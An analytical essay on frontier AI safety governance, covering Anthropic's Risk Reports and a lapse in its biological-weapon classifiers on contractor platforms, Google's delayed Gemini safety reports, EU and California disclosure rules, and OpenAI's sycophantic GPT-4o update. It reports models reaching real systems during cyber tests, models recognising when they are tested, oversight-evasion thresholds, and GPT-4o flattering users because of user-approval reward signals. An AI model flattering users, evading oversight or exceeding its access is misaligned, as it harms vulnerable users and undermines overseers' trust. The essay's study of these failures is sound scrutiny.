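Anthropic uses classifiers, separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers, to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. It introduced them in May 2025 with models that needed the extra protection. For the next eleven months, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. A software setting meant for internal use had turned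 off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody reviewed this traffic for misuse.

Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors lacked the screening to keep out even the kind of attacker in Anthropic's threat model. Anthropic acknowledged that a would-be attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

The company later used one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus a random sample of 30 test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. This conclusion seems reasonable, but it depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right conversations.

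Anthropic nevertheless raised its February rating for this threat from "very low" to "low", partly because the discovery made it seem more likely that there were other unknown gaps. The February report had not covered the contractor platforms.

Under separate reporting, both halves of the analysis could have remained accurate. The model's knowledge of biology had not changed, and the classifiers still worked wherever they ran, but the number of people who could reach the model without going through them had changed. Suppose a filter stops 95 of every 100 dangerous requests it checks, but 2 in 100 arrive through a channel that has no filter. About 7 in 100 then get through (0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02), instead of 5. The filter's test score is still 95%, and the capability score is unaffected, so an estimate of residual risk has to include the unfiltered channel.

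The joint format also made it easier for Anthropic to correct itself. Because it had published a rating for a particular threat, it could later say that the rating was too favourable. A Safeguards Report that found the ASL-3 standard satisfied would have been harder to correct incrementally.

But the joint format did not lead Anthropic to the gap, since the first Risk Report came out while the filters were still off. The gap dated from the two-report era, and version 2.2 required Anthropic to show equivalent protection whenever it gave trusted users a model with reduced safeguards. Arguably, Anthropic should have caught it under either procedure. Catching it required someone to know that the contractor platforms existed, think of them as a way to reach a dangerous model, and check the setting, which no change in report format ensures.

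The August report describes a second failure on the same platforms. Several contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, again without the biological classifiers. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip.

### Old news and uncertain ratings

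Risk Reports are thorough partly because they are slow. Since July, each one has had a coverage date, up to 30 days before publication, and Anthropic doesn't guarantee complete information about events after that date. The August report used the full 30 days and covers events up to 15 July. If Anthropic then waits six months to publish the next report, an event on 16 July could go unreported for about seven months.

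Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI companies, complains about this lag in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He writes that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like "quite a while". Anthropic replies, in effect, that it wants these reports to be more complete than system cards and to stay useful for months, which is hard if staff must keep adding late changes.

The updates between reports reduce the problem, but only for new models. No similar rule requires a prompt public update if Anthropic discovers that a safeguard has failed. For example, the contractor gap closed in April, but the public account came about four months later. Some of the old separation therefore remains, because a rise in capability can trigger an immediate analysis, while Anthropic usually doesn't report a drop in protection until the next report.

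The August report covers an internal model it calls Model 2, which Anthropic has no plans to release. Anthropic considers it somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, until then one of its strongest models. Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. If the process had reviewed only public releases, outsiders might not have known that Model 2 existed. However, Model 2 had not been through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests, so the capability evidence in the joint analysis was incomplete.

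The evidence on automated research is also getting weaker. Anthropic's clearest tests have become too easy to measure further gains, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* expresses noticeably less confidence in the "low" rating for this threat. The company now relies more on judgements about its own pace of work, which it says AI has increased significantly but not yet doubled. Putting weak capability evidence beside good safeguards evidence can at least show readers which of the two the argument depends on more.

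The rating for misalignment went from "very low" to "low" for a different reason. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it had become less certain after incidents in which AI models got into real systems during cyber tests. It repeated this explanation when it released Claude Fable 5.1. Joint assessment was useful here because a failure in capability testing changed the misalignment rating.

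Mowshowitz agrees with the new rating but doubts some of the reasoning behind it. Anthropic argues that its monitoring would probably reveal serious misbehavior by a model. He replies that the company noticed its models' access to the internet during tests only when it went back over the records. He also finds it odd that the report still leaves cyberattacks out of its main threats, although he understands the argument that they may not be catastrophic enough on their own. Anthropic tests for cyber capabilities and reports the results in system cards, but the policy does not require it to combine those results with safeguards in the same kind of residual-risk estimate. The same is true of nuclear and radiological weapons, which version 2.2 covered but version 3.0 leaves off its main list.

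### Thresholds and the promise to pause

Anthropic introduced the joint report in the same policy rewrite that weakened its commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in its first policy, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Version 2.2 retained much of this. If Anthropic could not meet ASL-3 or find equally good temporary measures, it had to withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. It also had to stop training equally capable models until it met the security standard.

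Version 3.0 turns the strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them on its own. Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model in two main situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and this commitment lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained catastrophic risk, in which case it must delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

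Anthropic argues that a company that pauses alone may make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace. Its April revision made clear that it can still pause in other circumstances. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

Both have a point. The old promise was never absolute, since a footnote in version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protections. But the old reports, although less informative, had firmer consequences. If Anthropic failed to make its case in a Safeguards Report, that restricted what it could do next. Now Anthropic can go ahead even if a Risk Report concludes that a threat is serious, as long as it decides that the benefits justify doing so.

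The thresholds have also changed. In February, the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons was the ability to "significantly help" groups such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Since May, a model has had to be able to replace the scarce experts such a project would otherwise depend on. According to The Next Web, the August report concludes that Anthropic's models may provide significant uplift to the relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. With that level of uplift, they might well have met the February threshold.

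Anthropic says the change better matches the threat it is worried about. The revision also made the threshold stricter in one respect, by lowering the amount of harm involved from far worse than COVID-19 to comparable with it. Mowshowitz accepts that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring the others. He expects AI companies to revise a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it falls short of it. He would like them to honour thresholds even when that seems unnecessary, because commitments are meant to limit later rationalisation.

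The joint report makes such changes less of a problem for readers, who can see that Anthropic believes its models may give significant help to weapon-makers, whatever it decides about the threshold. They would learn less from a bare "not crossed". But the report also makes the changes easier for Anthropic to justify, because the company can cite its long, candid discussion of risk as a reason why a missed or altered threshold matters less.

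### Who checks the two executives

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) still decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about it. The RSO also interprets the policy and oversees its implementation. Combining the reports gave them both better information without reducing their power.

Anthropic has given the trust a larger role in response to some of these concerns. Since April 2026, the company has had to brief the trust regularly on training, tests and safeguards. The trust can now also demand an external review of a Risk Report, and the reviewers need its approval. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions are right.

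Otherwise, external review is compulsory only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge its conclusions. Revisions to that threshold therefore affect external review as well as safeguards. In July, for example, Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI was greatly speeding up research but other factors were slowing it enough to keep overall progress steady. Anthropic reasoned that the trend might then continue without accelerating. This interpretation also delays compulsory external review.

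Some evidence suggests that external review would be worth having. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research, although the policy apparently didn't require a review. Anthropic had argued that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report does not adequately support this. METR (2026) also published an updated review that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make, and the criticism remained. This shows that two executives had approved an argument that a well-informed outsider, with access to some confidential material, found insufficient. It doesn't show that the risk was high, because METR was judging the argument.

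By the time Anthropic published the August report, the trust had not asked for an external review of it. Mowshowitz thinks it should do so next time at the latest. He was at first sceptical of Risk Reports, though, and now thinks he was wrong, because Anthropic disclosed a lot of alarming information that it could have withheld.

Anthropic had Mythos 5 conduct an unusual internal review of its draft report. It gave the model access to company documents, code and internal messages, and asked whether the draft left out or misrepresented what staff knew. The review describes the draft as largely faithful but criticises one part as more reassuring than the full record supports. It also objects that an incident was removed entirely when it could have been described in general terms. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair, but did not delay the report to address them. As the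 review acknowledges, an AI model is an awkward judge of its maker's safety claims, and it can't replace METR or another outside group.

Anthropic raised the misalignment rating, and the same review mentions that senior staff disagreed about whether to do so. If so, people with opposing views argued over one shared assessment before publication, which is what a joint report should make possible.

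### Reporting a breach of the policy

Employees need another way to report concerns if they believe the executives have broken the policy. Under version 2.2, staff could report a suspected breach anonymously to the RSO, and complaints about the RSO's conduct could go to the board. Most complaints therefore went to the person responsible for carrying out the policy, who might have approved the decision in question.

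Since version 3.0, staff have been able to choose who receives their complaint, and the choices include at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. This matters, for example, to a safety researcher whose manager works for the RSO and who thinks a report left out an unfavourable test. If the complaint is about the RSO, the choices must also include a board member. Anthropic must investigate promptly, protect the person who complained from retaliation and tell the board about complaints every quarter, whether or not it finds them justified. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly.

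Anthropic published a fuller version of its procedure in March 2026, which also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach.

The alternative executive may still answer to the chief executive, who approves Risk Reports with the RSO. The policy has no matching rule that sends complaints about the chief executive to the board. The channel also deals with breaches of the policy, and a Risk Report can follow every required step and still be wrong. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised staff a way to raise any issue related to the policy, including the overall risk from its models. Versions 3.0 and 3.4 omit that promise, although many employees receive the Risk Reports and can object to them. At least 200 now get the full text, and other staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. Until July, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to the full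 text. Anthropic narrowed access because it was growing and some information was too sensitive to share so widely. This is a sensible security measure, but it leaves fewer people able to spot a mistake.

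## Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the rules on publishing safety reports

In March 2025 Google released its strongest AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to the public and advertised its test scores. It published the first safety document about three weeks later and a full report after about three months. Some critics suspected that Google had released the model before finishing its safety tests. The delay is clear, but there is little evidence that tests were missing, and outsiders still don't know what Google's decision-makers had read when they approved the launch.

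The European Union and California now have rules on when companies must report. Google's practice had also improved considerably by the end of 2026.

### From test scores to a safety report

Google claimed at launch that Gemini 2.5 Pro "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The model also took first place in Chatbot Arena, where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models. It scored 1437, against 1406 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5*.

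On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the company had tested the model before release and that a safety report was "forthcoming". A day later, TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) reported that Google had not yet published the model card because it considered the release "experimental", and that the card would come later.

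Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April and was six pages long. In it, Google promised a technical report once the model family was generally available, along with separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". By 9 May Google had removed the promise of separate reports from the card's introduction. On 27 June Google (2025) updated the card for general availability and referred readers to the longer technical report. Google had found the model significantly more capable than its predecessors in some dangerous areas, but below all of the company's thresholds for severe risk.

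Waiting had some merit, because Google released one version in March, another in May and a final one in June, and a full report on the first might have been out of date within weeks. But anyone could use the "experimental" model through Google's website for developers, and Google was soon offering it widely to American college students. An experimental model may also never get a model card. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page has no entry for Gemini 2.0 Pro, only a footnote saying that Google released it "as an experimental model only".

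Google had also made promises that are hard to reconcile with this exemption. At the White House in July 2023, it agreed to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. The reports were to include safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Google made similar commitments at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, with an exception for details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

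*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter in August accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust". They asked Google to count a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, name its outside testers, and give the exact dates of their tests.

### Late publication and missing tests

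*Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) includes two possible explanations for the thin, late card from Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank. He thought the card suggested that Google had not finished its safety tests before the release, or even by mid-April. He also said Google might have finished the tests and decided to withhold the results until the full release.

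The second explanation fits better with what Google has said. Its spokesperson said in April that development tests and what the company calls assurance evaluations both took place before the release. In the spring, Google had not answered whether the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5, but in August it said the institute had. *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) also notes that Google held back some safety findings for a separate audit, so a short public card doesn't necessarily mean there were few tests.

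All of this comes from Google or describes its policy, and none of it shows when each test ended. The testing dates that British lawmakers requested would do more to settle the dispute than a longer model card, which could include more results without showing that any of them existed on launch day.

The dates would also help show what the people who approved the launch could have read. If some of the safety results arrived in May, those people approved the launch on incomplete evidence. The public record doesn't show whether this happened, so Gemini 2.5 Pro is a poor example of an internal silo.

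The delay still meant that for three weeks, businesses and independent researchers could read how well the model performed but had almost no information on how it might fail. Bankston also worried about Google's plan to publish a full safety report only "once per model family". Versions fine-tuned for coding or cybersecurity can behave quite differently from the original model, and under that plan Google might not publish separate results for them.

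### How Google's framework handles the findings

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, took its current form on 17 April 2026. Google first assesses "inherent risk", meaning what a model could contribute to without appropriate safeguards. Staff compare its abilities with Critical Capability Levels, which are thresholds for severe harm in four areas:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
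- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
- AI research and misalignment.

Version 3.1 added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for weapons and for misalignment. A model reaches the misalignment threshold if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a significant loss of human control.

If a model reaches either kind of threshold, staff develop safeguards, test them and assess the remaining risk. A model at a critical level also needs a safety case. Google may release it only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. That body can consider how well the safeguards work, how many people will have access, and whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker protections.

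On paper, Google therefore considers capability and safety findings together before release but, as at OpenAI, only for models that reach a threshold. The new lower thresholds extend this to more models for weapons and misalignment risks, but not for hacking or manipulation.

The framework requires safeguards against misuse only for external releases, because Google thinks background checks and access limits deal well enough with employees who might abuse a model. Its misalignment rules also cover high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research.

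Google can skip the full capability assessment for a "low-risk" external release if the governance function judges the residual risk acceptable. Only small, private releases to particular groups count as low-risk, so an experimental release to the general public would not qualify. If Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro under today's framework, it would have to finish the assessment first, but the framework sets no deadline for publishing the results.

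The framework also does not identify the governance function. Google (2026) gave more detail in a February report on responsible AI. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, and other forums review the products built on those models. An AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board, complements these reviews.

Google doesn't say in the framework that the Launch Review forum is the body that accepts residual risk, though that is a natural assumption. It is also unclear whether the council can overrule the forum or only advises on longer-term questions. Because models and products are reviewed separately, a product could also add tools that the model's reviewers never considered.

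### GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a safety report on it. According to Kahn and Nolan, the company's reason was that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3, did better on many benchmarks.

This argument is reasonable for capability, since GPT-4.1 is unlikely to add much to the worst case if o3 is the stronger model and OpenAI has assessed o3's dangerous skills. But it doesn't carry over to safeguards, because a weaker model can be easier to jailbreak. OpenAI was also advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety tests had found some risks below the company's limit for release. Customers had no matching safety comparison between the two models. As with Gemini, the missing document doesn't show that OpenAI skipped the tests.

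xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has a "last updated" date of 20 August 2025. It may have replaced an earlier version, so this date alone doesn't show how long Grok 4's users waited for safety information.

### Results before and after safeguards

A safety report can be published on time and still omit half the evidence. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, compared what companies had published about an earlier set of models. It looked for two kinds of result: tests of dangerous capabilities before the company adds safeguards, and tests of the model with its safeguards in place.

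Of the companies compared, only OpenAI had published detailed results for a model, o1, both with safeguards on and in a version that rarely refused. Anthropic had tested versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused, but had not published results with safeguards on. Google had done the reverse for Gemini 1.5. Alibaba had published basic results with safeguards on for Qwen-2.5. Meta had published little more than a statement that it had detected no meaningful help to attackers from Llama 3.1. DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation for R1.

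To show why this matters, Bowen and colleagues ran two tests. They first asked four models questions about potentially dangerous chemistry, worded mildly enough to avoid refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered |
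|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

A reader who saw only the first set of results would put o1 and GPT-4o in the same class. The second set alone would make o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro look about equally safe, although o1 has more of the relevant chemistry knowledge and would be more dangerous if an attacker got past its refusals. A low score with safeguards on may also mean only that the model lacks the knowledge to help, in which case a successor with more knowledge could be much worse.

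Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment is only an illustration. They had no access to models without safeguards, so they used mild questions in place of a real capability test, and the cutoffs they used to separate safer models from riskier ones were arbitrary. Their comparison also leaves out Gemini 2.5 Pro. By July 2025, Google had published numerical results for that model's weapons-related capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) rates those results as moderately detailed and Anthropic's account of Claude 4 Opus as highly detailed.

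### The European code of practice

The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI has a safety and security chapter for the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, but the code helps companies meet duties in the AI Act that have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. A company that doesn't sign has to show that it complies in some other way. The Act's timetable gave the European Commission power to enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, so a late report carried little legal risk in the first year.

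The code requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk based on what models can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes a further requirement that at least one tier must be one the model has not reached. The company therefore has to define the next dangerous level of capability before a model reaches it.

A signatory must then write a Model Report before putting the model on the European market. The report covers the results of the risk assessment, the safeguards, and the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. This is, in effect, the kind of combined argument that Anthropic adopted voluntarily in its Risk Reports. But the company sends the report to the Commission's AI Office, and the public is entitled to much less, so a company could meet its European deadline while outside researchers were still waiting for a model card.

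The code also assigns roles in managing risk within the company. Senior executives who run research or product development are responsible for the risks their work creates, so the people building the model can't leave safety to another department. Another executive supports and monitors the management of those risks, and must not also run the risky activities. The board oversees this arrangement, and a separate assurance role, such as internal audit, checks whether it works.

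Google's published framework is vague by comparison. It refers to responsibilities that are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" but doesn't name the people or bodies that hold them. Google may have given the AI Office more detail.

### California's Senate Bill 53

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which gives formerly voluntary policies some legal force. The framework must explain how the company sets the capability thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to comply with this law.

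The law also requires large developers to publish their risk summaries by the time they release a new or substantially modified model, a deadline that was missing in the Gemini 2.5 Pro case. They must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A company could still argue that an experimental release doesn't count as deployment, which is the ambiguity the British lawmakers wanted Google to remove.

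The summaries of risk from internal use go to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. The public doesn't automatically see them.

The state attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for Google, though a public finding that it had broken the law might hurt it more. The law requires summaries but leaves much of their content to the company and doesn't require an outside audit, so it will probably do more to prevent late reports than thin ones.

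### Gemini 4 Argon

Google's reports had grown by the time these rules took effect. It published a separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) in November 2025, the month it released that model. Google DeepMind now puts full results in such safety reports and summaries in model cards.

Google released Gemini 4 Argon, its flagship model of late 2026, in two stages. It announced the model on 30 September (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*) but limited access to trusted cybersecurity partners. It published capability results the same day, including a record 77.9% on a test of long software engineering tasks, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. The general release to developers and businesses followed on 13 October, according to CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses*.

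The model card has the same date, as does Dragan and Popa's (2026) post on the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The full *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is dated only October, but it probably appeared with them. The scores therefore still came out about two weeks before the safety report, but the wider public seems to have received the model and the report together, which is a clear improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

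Google had a fair reason for the gap, since it was using feedback from early testers to adjust the safeguards. This reason is less convincing for partners in its Fairwind Program, which gives vetted defenders a version of Argon without its cyber guardrails. The most important results for them are those showing how dangerous the model is without the guardrails, and Google could have published those in September.

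The report provides both kinds of evidence that Bowen and colleagues asked for, by assessing dangerous capabilities and testing how much harmful use the safeguards cover and how well they resist jailbreaks. Google concluded that it could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching its critical thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons, as well as the lower threshold for evading oversight. The chapter on misuse safeguards has sections on hacking and weapons but none on manipulation. This fits the framework, which requires a residual-risk assessment only for thresholds a model has reached, but it gives readers less evidence about the risk of manipulation if the capability result is wrong.

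The report is 217 pages long, much more than the "meager" documentation that Bankston complained about in 2025. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes its length but complains that he often could not tell what a score meant, and that Google switched between older models in its comparisons so that Argon always came out ahead. He also notes that Argon is much better than earlier models at recognising when it is being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret. Google, like its main competitors, increasingly runs many tests and then makes an overall judgement. Mowshowitz thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one that only wants to look safe. The major companies' decisions have seemed reasonable to him so far, but he sees none of them willing to commit to anything.

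## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users complained that it now praised almost anything they told it. The company withdrew the update within days. Before the launch, some of its staff had tried the new version and thought something was off. OpenAI considered their warning and went ahead because users in a trial had liked the model.

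Outsiders know more about this decision than about most launches, because OpenAI published two accounts of it. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared on 29 April, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gave a much fuller explanation three days later. In *The New York Times*, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) added details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

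Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model may exploit quirks in the people who rate its answers to make them look better without improving them. The milder form is flattery, as when the April version of GPT-4o told one user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. OpenAI found that the model also fuelled people's anger, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse.

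### The evidence before the launch

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of the update and kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. By launch day the company had four kinds of evidence.

Offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, covered maths, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness. The results were generally good, including those on behaviour. But none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour, explicitly discouraged it. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

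The safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm that a malicious user might cause with the model's help. A user who wants encouragement to send an angry email isn't malicious. The tests did include questions on suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for deception and for hallucination, which is when a model makes things up, but used those results more to track progress than to block a release. The Safety Advisory Group's framework covers only severe harm, so flattery was far outside its scope.

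OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. One candidate, known internally as HH, did best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. An A/B test is a good way to find out what people like, but flattery that pleases users improves a model's results. Because those results are averages, they can also hide serious harm to a few vulnerable users.

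The last check was a "vibe check" by the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone. Experienced staff talked to the model and judged whether it behaved as the Model Spec intended. They could notice problems that no test covered, and one member of the team said that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. But the team had only an impression to weigh against the other results, and OpenAI later acknowledged that its process for reviewing behaviour was less formal than its process for established safety risks.

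The two accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the team used the word "sycophancy" internally but was vaguer in its official feedback. In that case, the people who approved the launch may never have received the most useful part of the warning.

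### How training may have produced the flattery

During this stage of training, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-rated answers more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and included fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

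OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes together may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. It believed they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably made the shift larger. It was less sure about memory, which made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the available evidence did not show that it did so in general.

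A hypothetical example shows how two changes that are harmless separately can do this together. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 30 points above a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 35 points higher. If engineers add one new signal at a quarter of the total weight, the frank answer still scores about 14 points higher (0.75 × 30 − 0.25 × 35). If they add both at a quarter each, the flattering answer scores 2.5 points higher (0.5 × 35 − 0.5 × 30). Testing either change alone would not reveal the problem. OpenAI's changes also included memory and fresher data, which are not reward signals.

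Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that OpenAI's teams identified the cause as too much weight on the exchanges users had liked. This explanation is probably right, but neither post-mortem includes an experiment that removes one change at a time.

If that is right, the A/B test was a particularly weak check on this update. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used their approval again to judge the result, so any bias in the first measurement was likely to recur in the second.

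### From release to rollback

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". Complaints followed almost immediately, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw it. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation, to reduce the worst effects. They started the full rollback on Monday, and it took about 24 hours.

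Somewhat oddly, users in the trial liked a model that so many others found unbearable. OpenAI explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Compliments are pleasant at first but become grating with repetition. But the complaints came mainly from OpenAI's most vocal users, and perhaps most people never minded. If so, a larger or longer trial of the same kind would still have favoured HH.

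The rollback also didn't get rid of the problem. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March that it described as more balanced. But Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports that Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because an earlier version would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. The company still gave more weight to capability, even though everyone involved knew by this point that sycophancy was a problem. It did adjust GG's system prompt, but later acknowledged that this has less effect than changing the training.

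HH was in general use for only four days, so it cannot explain most of the harm that people later linked to ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot in 2025. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. By October 2026, OpenAI faced at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. These cases suggest that the decision to keep GG had greater consequences than the release of HH, though they don't prove that the model caused any particular crisis.

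### A failure of reporting or of judgement

Different parts of OpenAI knew different things. The product staff knew that people liked HH and returned to it. The safety tests had given no reason to block it. The Model Behavior team thought something was off about it and may have known exactly what. Other researchers were studying emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a chatbot reflects a user's feelings or opinions back at them, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

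In March, Altman and other leaders had also received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked a few colleagues to look into the emails. The previous autumn, OpenAI's safety researchers had worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a month-long study of 981 people, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may be a result of distress as well as a cause of it, but the finding was still a reason to be wary of counting daily return visits as a success. Hill and Valentino-DeVries suggest that OpenAI connected the finding with sycophancy only after the April launch.

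The people who decided to launch the update, whom OpenAI doesn't name, knew about the main conflict in the evidence, so the reporting was not completely siloed. OpenAI describes the choice as whether to withhold the update, despite good test and trial results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". They launched it because of the positive signals from users.

The lack of a sycophancy test is a better explanation, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company saw it as the main lesson. A poor sycophancy score would have been harder to dismiss than a feeling, especially if it could block the launch. But the decision to keep GG suggests that strong results elsewhere might have outweighed even a well-understood problem. The rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure for the product team, and HH did well on it. Giving so much weight to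 favourable user data therefore probably did the most damage, and the lack of a test made that much easier. Separate reporting played a smaller part, by keeping the research on emotional reliance out of the launch process and perhaps by making the testers' warning less clear.

OpenAI's decision to release the update had some justification at the time. Experienced testers probably have vague misgivings about many models, and a company that blocked a launch whenever they did would release very little. To judge the decision, outsiders would need to know how often the Model Behavior team had objected to updates that turned out fine. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year, but its account covers the testers' reactions to only this one.

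### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI said it would:

- treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch
- add tests for sycophancy to the launch process
- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before its launch
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

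OpenAI's first and most demanding promise was to block launches on the basis of imperfect measurements or staff impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. Under that rule, the Model Behavior team's misgivings could have stopped HH.

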